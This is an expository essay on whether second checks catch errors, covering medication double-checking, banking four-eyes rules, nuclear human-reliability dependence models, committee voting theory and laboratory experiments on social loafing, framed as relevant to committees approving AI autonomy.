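# Do second checks catch errors? Evidence from hospitals, banks and laboratories, and what it implies for approving AI autonomy

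## What a second check is and how its success is measured

In a second check, one person's work takes effect only after another person has examined it. Hospitals ask two nurses to verify certain drug doses before a patient receives them, and banks ask a second employee to approve a loan or release a payment. Bankers use the term "four-eyes principle" for the general rule that an action needs the agreement of at least two people, and "maker-checker" for an arrangement where one employee prepares a transaction and another approves it. These checks rely on the second person noticing what the first one missed. A company relies on much the same idea when it asks a committee whether to give an AI system more autonomy, meaning a wider range of actions it may take without a person approving each one.

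### One dose from prescription to patient

Suppose a doctor prescribes 2 mg of morphine for a child who weighs 20 kg, at 0.1 mg per kilogram. A pharmacist reviews the order and supplies ampoules that hold 10 mg in 1 ml. On the ward, a nurse works out that 2 mg is 0.2 ml, draws that amount into a syringe, confirms the child's identity and gives the injection. Any of these steps can go wrong. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) cites estimates that errors occur in 20 to 25% of administered doses. It also points out that administration is the last step, so nobody further along can intercept a nurse's mistake as they could a doctor's or pharmacist's.

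The second nurse usually checks the drug after her colleague has drawn it up and before the child receives it. If the order is for 2 mg and her colleague has confused milligrams with millilitres and drawn up 2 ml, the syringe holds 20 mg, ten times the dose. The second nurse can catch that by reading the order, doing the arithmetic and looking at the syringe. She can also catch the wrong ampoule, the wrong child, or a dose that another nurse already gave an hour ago. She will have more trouble if the order itself is wrong. If someone recorded the child's weight as 44 kilograms instead of 44 pounds, the order will be for 4.4 mg, and the calculation and the syringe will both match it.

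What a checker catches also depends on what her colleague tells her beforehand. *Independent Double Checks*, by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American medication-safety organisation, distinguishes between independent and primed double checks. In an independent double check, two people separately verify each step, and neither knows the other's result. In a primed double check, the person asking for the check tells the checker what to expect. For example, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and asks, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The checker then tends to see 5 units (confirmation bias). Yet in a 2016 study cited by ISMP, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a good double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

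Whether a second check is independent depends on what the checker has already seen, not on when the check is done. Two nurses who separately calculate the morphine dose and then compare answers are checking in parallel. ISMP also describes a check in sequence, in which a pharmacist recalculates a chemotherapy dose and prepares the syringe, and a nurse later starts again from the order. The nurse's check is still independent if she finishes her own calculation before looking at the pharmacist's figure.

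In bank lending, the second check often follows the first without that independence. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examines how six Swiss retail banks rate their small-business clients. A loan officer, who deals with the client, proposes a credit rating. When the bank's rules require approval, a credit officer on the risk side reviews the whole file and accepts or changes the rating. The file includes the proposed rating, so the credit officer knows from the start what answer the loan officer is hoping for.

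A committee vote differs from both kinds of check. Two nurses must agree before the child gets the morphine, so either can stop the dose by refusing. A committee of five that decides by majority can go ahead over two objections, so a lone objector has to persuade two colleagues to block a decision. Requiring everyone's agreement makes it rarer, other things being equal, to approve something that should be stopped (a false approval), but more common to stop something that should go through (a false rejection). Committee members also tend to read the same papers and hear one another speak before they vote, which is closer to priming than to independence. Applying a result about pairs of nurses to a committee therefore requires further argument.

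### Slips, poor judgements and misconduct

A nurse who knows the right dose but draws up 2 ml instead of 0.2 ml has made a slip, and she would agree at once that the syringe is wrong. Slips are the most promising target for a second person, though some are harder to catch than others. ISMP separates endogenous errors, which arise inside one person's head, such as a miscalculation, from exogenous errors, which arise from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A colleague will rarely make the same miscalculation but may well misread the same label. Statisticians would call two misreadings of the same label dependent, meaning that the second checker is more likely to miss the error if the first missed it. Koyama and colleagues are more hopeful than ISMP and suggest that independent checking could reduce exogenous errors too. ISMP's caution seems safer for something like an illegible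 order, because keeping the nurses apart doesn't make the handwriting easier to read.

A poor judgement is harder to recognise. Perhaps this child should not have morphine at all, or should have less because of her kidney function. In one part of ISMP's checklist, the checker compares the drug, dose, route and patient with the prescriber's order. In another, headed cognitive checks, the checker judges whether the drug suits the diagnosis and whether the dose is appropriate for this patient's weight, age and laboratory values. The checker can't settle those questions by reading the order sheet. Competent people can disagree about the answers, and people with the same training can make the same mistake. A junior nurse may also see the problem and not tell a senior one, which ISMP lists among the common reasons that double checks fail.

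Deliberate misconduct is a different problem, because anyone who intends to deceive can plan around the check or recruit the checker. If the nurse means to inject half the morphine and keep the rest, she can wait until her colleague has checked the syringe and left. Brown and colleagues give separate reasons why banks use the four-eyes principle. Banks expect it to prevent fraud and enforce rules, and it may also improve decisions by pooling what two people know.

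Their own data show that people adapt to a check even when nobody is committing fraud. Loan officers, whose pay and promotion depended directly or indirectly on how much they lent, proposed higher ratings when they knew a credit officer would review those ratings. People can't adapt their slips to a check in this way, because they don't plan them.

For this reason, evidence about one target settles little about the others. If a trial found that second nurses catch almost every wrong vial, a bank could learn almost nothing from it about whether credit officers improve lending decisions, where no label shows the correct answer. Two signatures on a payment could also be useful even if second checks on wards did poorly. Dual control of payments may work mainly by deterrence, which cannot prevent slips such as a nurse misreading a decimal point. A clerk who needs an accomplice may never attempt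 the theft, so the control could be working even if the bank had caught no frauds.

### What studies measure

Researchers have tested whether double-checking works by measuring at least five different things, and a hospital can do well on one and badly on another.

Adherence is the share of required checks that staff carry out as the rule prescribes. Koyama and colleagues found that studies of adult patients reported adherence in 52% to 97% of administrations. An overall figure can hide low adherence at a single step. In one children's hospital in their review, observers watched 2,000 administrations and recorded adherence of 90% or more for 11 of 15 steps, but only 30% for the dose calculation, the step at which the tenfold morphine error arises.

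The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the checkers notice. Calculating it requires knowing how many errors there were, so many studies plant errors in a simulation. High adherence does not guarantee detection. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, a study of teams treating simulated emergencies in children, 29 errors were already present when the nurses reached the double-check, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of those cases, the two nurses discussed the step that was wrong but did not notice the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise for hospital staff, participants identified or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards but performed a median of one out of seven double-check items, so they presumably noticed most of what they did without the formal check.

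Another measure is the error rate, the number of errors that still reach patients per hundred or thousand doses. It is closer to what a hospital cares about, but it depends heavily on who counts the errors. *Double-checking medication administration* (Ramasamy, Baysari and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial published in 1992 that used chart audits and incident reports and found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The general estimate of 20 to 25% that Koyama and colleagues cite is about a hundred times higher. Differences in drugs and definitions must explain part of the gap, and another part arises because staff do not report errors they never noticed or would rather not disclose. Undercounting distorts a comparison most when it differs between the groups. In a trial of insulin injections in the same review, nurses in the double-check group reported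 their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records of the single-check group, a design that would favour double-checking even if it had no effect.

The main purpose of double-checking is to prevent harm to patients, but Koyama and colleagues found no study that had measured its effect on harm. This is because harm is rare enough to make the effect hard to measure. They put the share of administration errors that cause harm at about 1 to 4%. If 1,000 doses contain 200 errors, between two and eight of those errors injure someone. A check that prevented a quarter of all errors would then prevent between one injury per 2,000 doses and one per 500. To detect that difference reliably, a researcher would need to follow tens of thousands of doses in each group, or more. Rare catastrophes such as the tenfold morphine dose are even harder to study, although they are often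 the reason a hospital adopted the check.

The last measure is the time a check takes. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, says each second check takes six to nine minutes, and that nurses also lose time looking for a colleague, often interrupting that colleague's work. She directs a research centre on health-care safety at Macquarie University in Australia and is campaigning to end mandatory double-checking, so her article argues for one side. Second checks do take up nurses' time, however, and a check that prevents a few minor errors may still be a poor use of that time if the nurse could have been watching a deteriorating patient.

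Hospitals mostly have none of these measurements, only signatures. Two signatures beside the morphine entry show that two people signed, but not whether the second nurse recalculated the dose carefully, glanced at it, or just signed at the end of the shift. ISMP observes that some staff see the double check as simply a second signature or fingerprint scan that they must supply before work can go on. Rubber-stamping, which means approving something without examining it enough to find a reason to refuse, looks the same on paper as a careful check.

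Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that studies frequently count a documented second check as adherence, without assessing whether the check was independent or attentive. The two can differ widely. At one children's hospital whose policy required independent checks, nurses performed them in 1% of administrations, according to Westbrook.

### Why a count of caught errors is not enough

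Ramasamy and colleagues report one figure that appears to support double-checking and another that appears to undermine it, but even together they don't show whether the practice reduces errors. In one study, nurses recalled 259 administration errors, their own or other people's, and said that double-checking had revealed 79 of them (30.5%). In a large British children's hospital, staff reported 195 medication errors over five years, 130 of which (67%) had occurred despite a double-check.

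The critic's figure, the share of errors that happened despite a double-check, can be high simply because double-checking is common. Suppose nurses double-check 9,000 doses out of 10,000 and 1% of those have errors, compared with 2% of the 1,000 doses that get a single check. There are then 90 errors among the double-checked doses and 20 among the others, so 82% of all errors happened despite a double-check, even though the double-checked doses were half as likely to contain an error.

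The supporter's figure is misleading in the other direction because it leaves out what would have happened without the second nurse. Suppose nurses working alone make 100 errors, catch 60 of them on a last look at the syringe, and miss 40. When a second nurse is added, the first looks less carefully, knowing a colleague will check, and catches only 45. The second catches 15 of the remaining 55, so 40 errors still reach patients. The hospital's log shows 15 real errors caught by double-checking, even though double-checking has not reduced the number that reach patients.

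Psychologists call what the first nurse did social loafing or diffusion of responsibility. Social loafing is making less effort when a task is shared and individual contributions are hard to see. Diffusion of responsibility is feeling less answerable for a result because others share the duty. Westbrook blames social loafing for the failures of double-checking. An experiment could show whether it is strong enough to cancel the benefit of a second check, but a log of caught errors could not.

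The same gap weakens some of the best-known figures supporting second checks. ISMP cites studies in which independent double checks detected up to 95% of errors, and infers that a second check could cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. This assumes that every error the second person found would otherwise have reached the patient. It also assumes that 95% is typical. Detection rates in ISMP's table fall as low as 15%, for wrong-patient errors when the checklist did not prompt nurses to verify identity. Only one study in the table, a 2018 simulation, compares the detection rates of single and double checks.

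A fair test would assign nurses at random to work alone or with an independent second checker, give both groups the same errors to find, and count the results in the same way. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised simulation along these lines, in which the independent check added about five minutes to each set of medications.

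### How hospitals and banks adopted the rule

Both industries adopted second checks well before anyone ran such tests. For banks, the best-known endorsement came in 1997 from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes common standards for bank supervisors. In a consultative paper that April, the committee named the "four eyes" principle as one of three primary areas of internal control, along with organisational structures and accounting procedures, and told licensing authorities to determine that a new bank would follow it. The committee released the final version, *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (1997), on 22 September with the endorsement of the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries.

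The April paper explains "four eyes" as segregation of functions, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. These are different safeguards. Segregation of functions can stop one employee from both committing the bank's money and paying it out, even if nobody re-examines anyone's work.

Hospitals had started earlier. Westbrook traces the first accounts of double-checking to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering to reduce medication errors, and she writes that nobody tested it in clinical settings at the time. Koyama and colleagues, whose account is not fully independent because they come from the research centre Westbrook directs, also write that hospitals introduced the practice on the assumption that it would work, sometimes in response to a serious error after a single check. An engineer who adds redundancy by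 installing a spare pump assumes that the two pumps will fail for different reasons, and a pump does not work less hard because there is another one beside it.

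## What theory predicts when two people check the same thing

Suppose two people check the same work, each misses a share q of the errors, and the second is no more likely to miss an error because the first missed it. The second then misses a share q of what the first let through, so the pair misses q² of all errors. On that assumption, two nurses who each miss 10% of wrong doses would together miss 1%, and two who each miss a third would together miss a ninth.

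The rule also assumes that a nurse who notices an error says so, and that each nurse works as carefully in a pair as she would alone.

### Misses that go together

Statisticians describe dependence with a correlation, r. It is 0 when one nurse's miss gives no information about the other's, and 1 when both miss exactly the same errors. If each nurse misses a share q, the pair misses

q² + r·q(1 − q)

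If each nurse misses an error with probability q, and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability q² + rq(1 − q). The first term is the probability that both would miss it if their misses were independent. The second is the covariance of their misses, since r is that covariance divided by q(1 − q), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability q. Dividing the expression by q gives the share of the first nurse's misses that the second also misses, which is q + r(1 − q). With q at 10% and r at 0.5, the second nurse misses 55% of what the first missed, and the pair misses 5.5% of all errors, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

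The correlation can also be negative, as Herberger and Boring of Idaho National Laboratory point out in comparing ways to model dependence between human errors. This would happen if one nurse was good at arithmetic and the other knew the patients, so that each tended to catch what the other missed. Together they would miss a smaller share of errors than q².

Two nurses' misses can be correlated even if the nurses don't influence each other, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy, and each nurse misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard, and each nurse misses 50%. Each nurse then misses 30% overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 9% of the errors. But two nurses working in separate rooms would both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall, which is a correlation of about 0.19.

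### Dependence levels from the nuclear industry

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have had to estimate how often a second check catches an error, because safety can depend on one operator noticing that another left a valve in the wrong position. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, describe a plant where only one person was responsible for resetting each valve after a shutdown. They argue that even a checker who missed 10% of unacceptable conditions could have cut the overall probability of failure tenfold. Their book was a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final version appeared in 1983.

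The handbook's method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. It has five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates their formulas. In the table, k is the share of errors the second person would miss if she checked independently of the first. The last three columns give the share she misses of the errors the first person missed.

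| Level of dependence | Weight | Formula | If k is 1% | If k is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 1% | 10% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k)/20 | 6% | 14.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k)/7 | 15% | 23% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k)/2 | 50.5% | 55% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Each formula is a weighted average of certain failure and the second person's ordinary miss rate. When both people miss the same share of errors, the weight on certain failure equals the correlation r. Low dependence raises a miss rate of one third only to 37%, but it raises a miss rate of 1% to about 6%. At the high level, the checker in Swain and Guttmann who ordinarily misses 10% of errors misses 55%, so the check reduces errors less than twofold instead of tenfold.

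According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented technical basis for the weights and recommended revising them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park made a preliminary attempt to revise them, using data from students who ran a simulated reactor start-up. They estimate weights between 20% and 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, out of 12 to 16 runs. Also, the same student performed both actions, so the estimates can't show how often one person misses what another has missed.

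Analysts choose a level of dependence by considering how closely two tasks are related and how near they are in time and place. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains a later method that uses the same five levels but attributes dependence to mindset. On this view, one failure makes another more likely when people misunderstand the situation and carry that misunderstanding into the next task. New information from any source can remove the dependence between the failures.

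When several people check in turn, SPAR-H also requires analysts to assume at least moderate dependence for the second checker and at least high dependence for the third, unless they document a compelling reason for less. Whaley and colleagues restrict this rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters, for example because they know and trust each other and use no form. Suppose three such checkers would each miss 10% of errors alone. If they were independent, one error in 1,000 would get past all three. Under the SPAR-H minimums, the first misses 10% of errors, the second misses 23% of those, and the third misses 55% of what remains, which leaves about 13 in 1,000.

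The NRC has since developed another dependency model, IDHEAS-G, in which analysts work out how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions, then recalculate the chance that those actions fail. On a ward, analysts would ask what the second nurse sees when she checks. If she sees a filled syringe and a finished calculation rather than just the order, she is doing a different task from the first nurse, and her miss rate alone may be a poor guide to how well she will do it.

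### What one trial implies about nurses

In the 2026 randomised simulation, nurses looked for planted errors both alone and in pairs. The published detection rates allow a rough calculation of r, but this estimate is not a result of the trial itself.

Nurses working alone missed 33.7% of the errors. If their misses were independent, pairs should have missed 0.337², or 11.4%. They missed 22.3%, about twice as many. Solving

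0.223 = 0.337² + r × 0.337 × 0.663

gives r ≈ 0.49. Put another way, the second nurse missed about 66% of what the first had missed (22.3 divided by 33.7), when independence would have had her miss 34%. THERP's formula for high dependence gives 67%, and its formula for moderate dependence gives 43%.

This does not confirm THERP, because the weight of one half had no documented basis and the estimate of r is imprecise. Combining opposite ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the two detection rates gives values of r from about 0.1 to 0.9. That range is too wide, because it requires both rates to be off in opposite directions, but 0.49 is clearly not precise. The two rates also imply a benefit of 17% more errors detected, whereas the trial's adjusted estimate is 11%, which would raise r to about 0.67.

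The number also doesn't show why pairs did worse than independence predicts. The planted errors may have varied in difficulty. If nurses working alone missed 1% of half the errors and 67% of the other half, pairs who never influenced each other would miss about 22% overall, almost exactly what the trial found.

Social loafing could also produce this result. The calculation assumes that each nurse in a pair would still miss 33.7% of the errors. If both tried less hard and each caught only 53%, the pair would miss 22.3% even if their misses were uncorrelated. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know which nurse caught which error, and how each performed when checking for the same errors alone.

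The results by experience are a reason to take loafing seriously. Nurses with less than five years of experience missed 27% of errors alone and 33% in pairs. If each nurse worked as well in a pair as alone, a pair could not miss more errors than its first member, whatever the correlation. So either these nurses did worse individually when they had a partner, or the difference is due to chance, which is possible given the wide confidence intervals. The experienced nurses missed 36.8% alone and 17.5% in pairs, and the same calculation gives an r of only about 0.17 for them. The overall figure of 0.49 therefore combines two groups for whom a second check may work quite differently.

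### How much loafing cancels the benefit

A nurse working alone misses 33.7% of errors. If two nurses miss errors independently and each misses a share x, the pair misses x², which equals the share one nurse misses alone when x is about 58%. Each nurse's detection rate would therefore have to fall by more than a third, from 66% to about 42%, before the second nurse added nothing.

Dependence makes the benefit of a second check easier to lose. If r is 0.5, a fall to about 54% is enough to eliminate it. Even moderate loafing and dependence can therefore lead a hospital to use two nurses' time on a check that one could have done equally well.

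It also matters which nurse eases off. If the first stops looking altogether but the second works exactly as she would alone, the second still catches 66%, and the pair does no worse than a single checker. The pair can do worse only if the second nurse also slips below her usual standard. She has a reason to, because she believes a colleague has already checked.

### Two approvals and two kinds of mistake

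The calculations so far count only errors that get through, and leave out false rejections. A false rejection may only delay a dose, but it can lose a bank a good customer. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising approval decisions. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at one level and then at the next. In a polyarchy, evaluators decide separately, and one may approve a project that another has rejected.

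Suppose two evaluators judge projects independently, and each approves 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If both must approve, the share of bad projects that go ahead falls from 30% to 9%, but the share of good projects rejected rises from 10% to 19%. If one approval is enough, only 1% of good projects are rejected, but 51% of bad ones go ahead.

Whether a second approval is worth having depends on how many projects are good and how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose 80 of 100 loan applications are good, and a single officer approves 72 good loans and 6 bad ones. A second officer who reviews those 78 files would stop, on average, 4.2 of the bad loans and 7.2 of the good ones. The bank gains only if a bad loan loses more than about 1.7 times what a good one earns, and it must also pay for the second review. If only half of the applications were good, the second officer would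 stop 10.5 bad loans and 4.5 good ones. Leaving aside the cost of the review, the bank would then gain even if a bad loan lost half of what a good one earned.

Correlation weakens both effects. If r is 0.5 for both good and bad projects, two officers in series approve 85.5% of the good projects and 19.5% of the bad. The bank loses fewer good loans than it would with independent officers, but it gets much less protection against bad ones. An officer who approves every file stops no bad projects but also rejects no good ones, which may be part of why rubber-stamping can go on for a long time without anyone complaining.

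*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees. It works out the best committee size and how many members should have to agree when each further evaluation has a cost. A larger group can reduce both kinds of mistake if it doesn't require unanimity. With the same approval rates and independent judgements, a majority vote among five evaluators approves 99% of good projects and 16% of bad ones, which is better on both counts than one evaluator. A committee that requires all five to agree approves only 0.2% of bad projects, but it rejects 41% of good ones.

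### When it makes sense to ignore one's own doubts

All of this assumes that people approve projects at the same rates whatever the rule. But a second loan officer has good reason to judge differently, because she sees only files that her colleague has already approved, and 72 of those 78 are good. Among the files that worry her, 7.2 are good and 4.2 are bad, so a loan she would have turned down on her own reading is still good 63% of the time. If a bad loan loses about as much as a good one earns, she should approve everything. This would look like rubber-stamping, but she may have read every file carefully and made the right decision on each, given what she knew. The bank would be wrong to pay for her review, since it wouldn't change any decisions.

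But if the first officer reasons similarly, and passes doubtful files because he expects his colleague to stop the bad ones, his approval is weaker evidence than she thinks. Each is then relying on care that the other didn't take.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show that a related problem can arise among jurors who vote without seeing one another's votes. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so she should vote as if they had. If the others vote on their own view of the evidence, their votes are strong evidence of guilt and may outweigh her own impression that the defendant is innocent. But the others can reason in the same way, which makes their votes weaker evidence than she supposed.

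A committee of five illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose half of all proposals are good, each member privately forms an impression that is right 80% of the time, and members want to approve whatever is more likely good than bad. A proposal passes only if all five vote yes, so a member's vote matters only when the other four vote yes. If those four voted on their own impressions, a member with an unfavourable impression would put the odds that the proposal was good at 64 to 1, because each of the four favourable impressions multiplies the odds by 4 and her own divides them by 4. She would then vote yes despite her doubts, so sincere voting isn't stable.

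In a stable outcome, doubting members vote yes at a rate s that leaves them indifferent between yes and no. A good proposal then gets each member's vote with probability 0.8 + 0.2s, and a bad one with probability 0.2 + 0.8s. Doubting members are indifferent when the first probability is about 1.41 times the second (the fourth root of 4), which puts s at about 0.56. The committee then approves 11% of bad proposals and rejects 37% of good ones. If the same five people each voted on their own impression and the majority decided, they would approve about 6% of bad proposals and reject about 6% of good ones. Requiring unanimity therefore increases both kinds of error, including the false approvals it is meant to prevent.

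More members can make this worse, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer also show for juries. With two members instead of five, the same assumptions give a false approval rate of 4%. If a doubting member imagines that her one colleague votes yes, his favourable impression only cancels out her unfavourable one, so she has no reason to disregard her own. The argument therefore applies more strongly to large committees than to pairs, unless most proposals are good to begin with, as in the loan example.

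Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result also needs strong assumptions. Members must work out what their vote would mean in the one case where it decides the outcome, they must vote without first sharing what they know, and a failure to agree must end the matter, as an acquittal does. Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, changes the last two assumptions by allowing for mistrials or communication among jurors. He identifies general conditions under which jurors do best to vote sincerely, and shows that when they do, unanimity produces fewer trial errors than any other rule. A committee that talks before it votes, and can send a proposal back for more work, is closer to Coughlan's version than to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's.

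The five-member example also assumes two things that an institution can check. The first is that everyone wants the same result, which is doubtful when a loan officer earns more by lending and a credit officer doesn't. The second is that each yes vote adds separate evidence. Five members who have read the same summary, written by the proposer, have something closer to one impression than five. In that case, a member who sets aside her doubts because four colleagues seem satisfied is counting the same evidence four times.

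## Laboratory experiments on effort and honesty when two people share a decision

Two checkers may do no better than one if each works less hard than she would alone. Calculations can't show how much effort people hold back, but psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have measured it in a series of experiments. They compare how often people check something when they are solely responsible for it with how often they check when they believe a partner is checking it too. Economists have used a bribery game to test whether two officials who must agree are harder to corrupt than one.

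### Sharing a monitoring task

The Berlin task imitates the control room of a chemical plant. A participant does three jobs at once: she works out how much of each chemical to order, opens and closes valves in the right sequence to replace coolant, and monitors an automated system that controls a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the system displays a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it is about to take. To verify the diagnosis, she has to click on two readings and compare them with it. If she does nothing for five seconds, the next chamber replaces the current one. Every check takes time from her other two jobs, and skipping a check does no harm as long as the system is right.

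In a task of this kind, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found that people who believed they shared the monitoring with a crewmate checked less often than people working alone, and were more likely to miss a system failure. But the experiment could not show whether a pair did better than one person. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) explain in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that people working alone already checked so much that a pair had little room to improve on them.

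Cymek and colleagues therefore ran a new version, in which 36 participants, all but one of them students, monitored 144 chambers over about 48 minutes. Some worked alone. The others met a partner, sat next to her with a partition between them, and learned that only the pair's joint result would count. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 chambers, and people who shared the task fully checked 85. Pairs covered an average of 125, counting a chamber if either partner had checked it.

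The pairs covered 125 chambers, 11% more than the 112 covered by people working alone. Because this difference was not significant, Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully cancel the gain from a second person. Their data don't support quite so strong a claim, since an experiment with only about nine pairs can't distinguish an 11% increase from no increase. It may be more informative to compare the pairs with what they could have achieved. If two people had each checked as often as those working alone, and had skipped chambers independently, together they would have covered about 137. By that estimate, loafing removed about half of the benefit of a second person.

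The loss also grew during the session. People working alone checked slightly more as time went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less. The pairs were clearly ahead only for about the first eight minutes, and they had lost most of their lead by the end. The two groups reported similar motivation and felt similarly accountable for the task, so an institution might not learn much by asking its checkers whether they are still trying.

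The automated system in this experiment never failed, so the results show how often people checked, not how many errors they caught. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, included failures in two further experiments. People who shared the task and did not expect feedback on their own performance after the session found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair together found no more than one person working alone. Those who shared the task but expected this feedback found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals.

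It is surprising that a loss of only 25% could cancel the benefit of a second person. Suppose someone working alone catches eight in nine failures, and sharing the task cuts that by a quarter, to six in nine. Two such people who miss failures independently would together catch eight in nine, the same as one person working alone. But if someone working alone catches only half of the failures, a pair with the same 25% loss would still catch 61%. So either people working alone in these experiments did very well, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the pairs had an advantage too small for the experiments to detect.

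By the same arithmetic, if someone working alone catches 99% of errors, adding a second checker brings no improvement if both people's detection rates then fall to 90%. Loafing is therefore easiest to overlook where people are very reliable, because a slight drop in effort can cancel the value of the second check.

Feedback changed how participants behaved in the 2018 experiments, even though they received it only after the session. It can't have taught them to monitor better, so they must have behaved differently because they expected someone to look at their individual results. Two signatures under a joint result have the opposite effect because they don't show who noticed what. A hospital or bank could create the same expectation by recording each person's findings separately, although that would take some time and staff might resent it.

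A committee could become less reliable as it adds members. Sagan (2004), whose calculation Cymek and colleagues summarise, assumed that each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. On that assumption, a crew of two or three would be more reliable than a single operator, but larger crews would be progressively less reliable and eventually worse than one person. The Berlin experiments can't confirm the 15% figure because nobody in them worked in a group of more than two.

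### Checking after someone else

In the monitoring experiments, both partners worked at the same time, but nurses and bankers more often check one after the other. Cymek and Manzey (2022) adapted the plant task to study this sequential checking. One participant rated the quality of chemical products, and a second then rated the same products. The second participant could not see the first one's ratings in a blinded experiment, but could in a non-blinded one, where the ratings came from a partner who hardly ever made a mistake.

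*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which two people checked for defects one after the other. When the second person could not see the first person's ratings, neither put in less effort than people working alone. When the second person could see them, she checked considerably less, found fewer defects, and did not put the saved effort into her other tasks. The first person, who knew a colleague would see her ratings, did not cut back. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than one person did.

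These results give hospitals a reason besides confirmation bias to prefer independent double checks to primed ones. A nurse who can see her colleague's answer may check less carefully, particularly if that colleague has always been right before.

A colleague's record seems to matter more than her reputation. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek reviews, people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already checked the document, but not when the colleague was less reliable. In another study, researchers told some inspectors of copper parts that a very experienced colleague had already examined the images. The colleague found only 66% of the flaws, and these inspectors did no worse than others who had heard nothing about their colleague's experience. People may therefore check less carefully only once they have seen for themselves that few errors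 remain. This would be a problem for institutions, because their second checks would be weakest on the work of their best staff.

Cymek also ran two new experiments without the competing jobs. Participants searched 320 grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. The images contained 36 Es, along with 92 Fs that participants had to ignore. Each image was blurred except for a small rectangle around the mouse pointer, so Cymek could record how much of the image a participant inspected and for how long. Participants could take as long as they liked, but a coloured frame signalled when they were slow.

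Sixty people took part in the blinded experiment. Those working alone found 40% of the targets. In pairs, the first inspectors found 50% and the second inspectors 46%, and together they found 71%. The pairs marked 3.0 false targets each, compared with 1.6 for people working alone, but they found 11 more real ones.

There was no sign of loafing here, and hardly any sign that partners tended to miss the same targets. Given their individual detection rates, pairs would have found about 73% of targets if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was therefore only about 0.07, by a rough calculation that isn't in Cymek's paper. The same kind of calculation gave 0.49 for pairs of nurses in the randomised simulation. The difference may be due to the task. Cymek's inspectors were strangers who couldn't talk or see each other's marks, and they were all looking for the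 same letter, so the targets may have varied less in difficulty than medication errors do.

In the non-blinded experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed their partner had made. Cymek had scripted the marks to pick out every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. If the second inspectors had come to rely on the marks, they should have found fewer of the last nine targets than people working alone. They found 34%, and people working alone found 36%, which is not a significant difference. The second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first inspectors (7.0 seconds compared with 8.9), but people working alone spent 7.6 seconds, so part of that gap arose because the first inspectors took longer than usual.

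A reliable partner made people relax in the 2022 experiment but hardly at all in the 2024 one. Cymek suggests that workload may explain the difference, because the earlier participants had two other jobs and the later ones had none. If she is right, a nurse checking a colleague's work is more likely to rely on that colleague when she has six patients of her own than when checking is her only job. But the two tasks also differed in other ways, and groups of about 20 people can reveal only large effects.

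Cymek also reports that non-blinded pairs found 67% of the last nine targets, about as many as blinded pairs. But she calculated the pair scores afterwards by combining a real first inspector's finds with those of a second inspector who had never seen that person's marks, so the result does not show that the two procedures work equally well. A real non-blinded pair might have done worse, for example if the second inspector saw two correct marks and assumed the image contained nothing else.

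### Checking after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch replaced the human partner with a robot. They asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults, which took about 90 minutes. One group worked alone. The other believed that an industrial robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks wherever it had supposedly found a defect. The researchers had again scripted the marks, which covered 91 of the 96 defects. The five unmarked defects all appeared in the last quarter of the task.

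Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students checking after the robot found 3.3, or 22% fewer. But both groups spent about the same time on the boards and uncovered about the same share of each image. The researchers infer that students in the robot group still searched the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an institution can't verify that a check was careful by timing it or by confirming that the checker opened every page.

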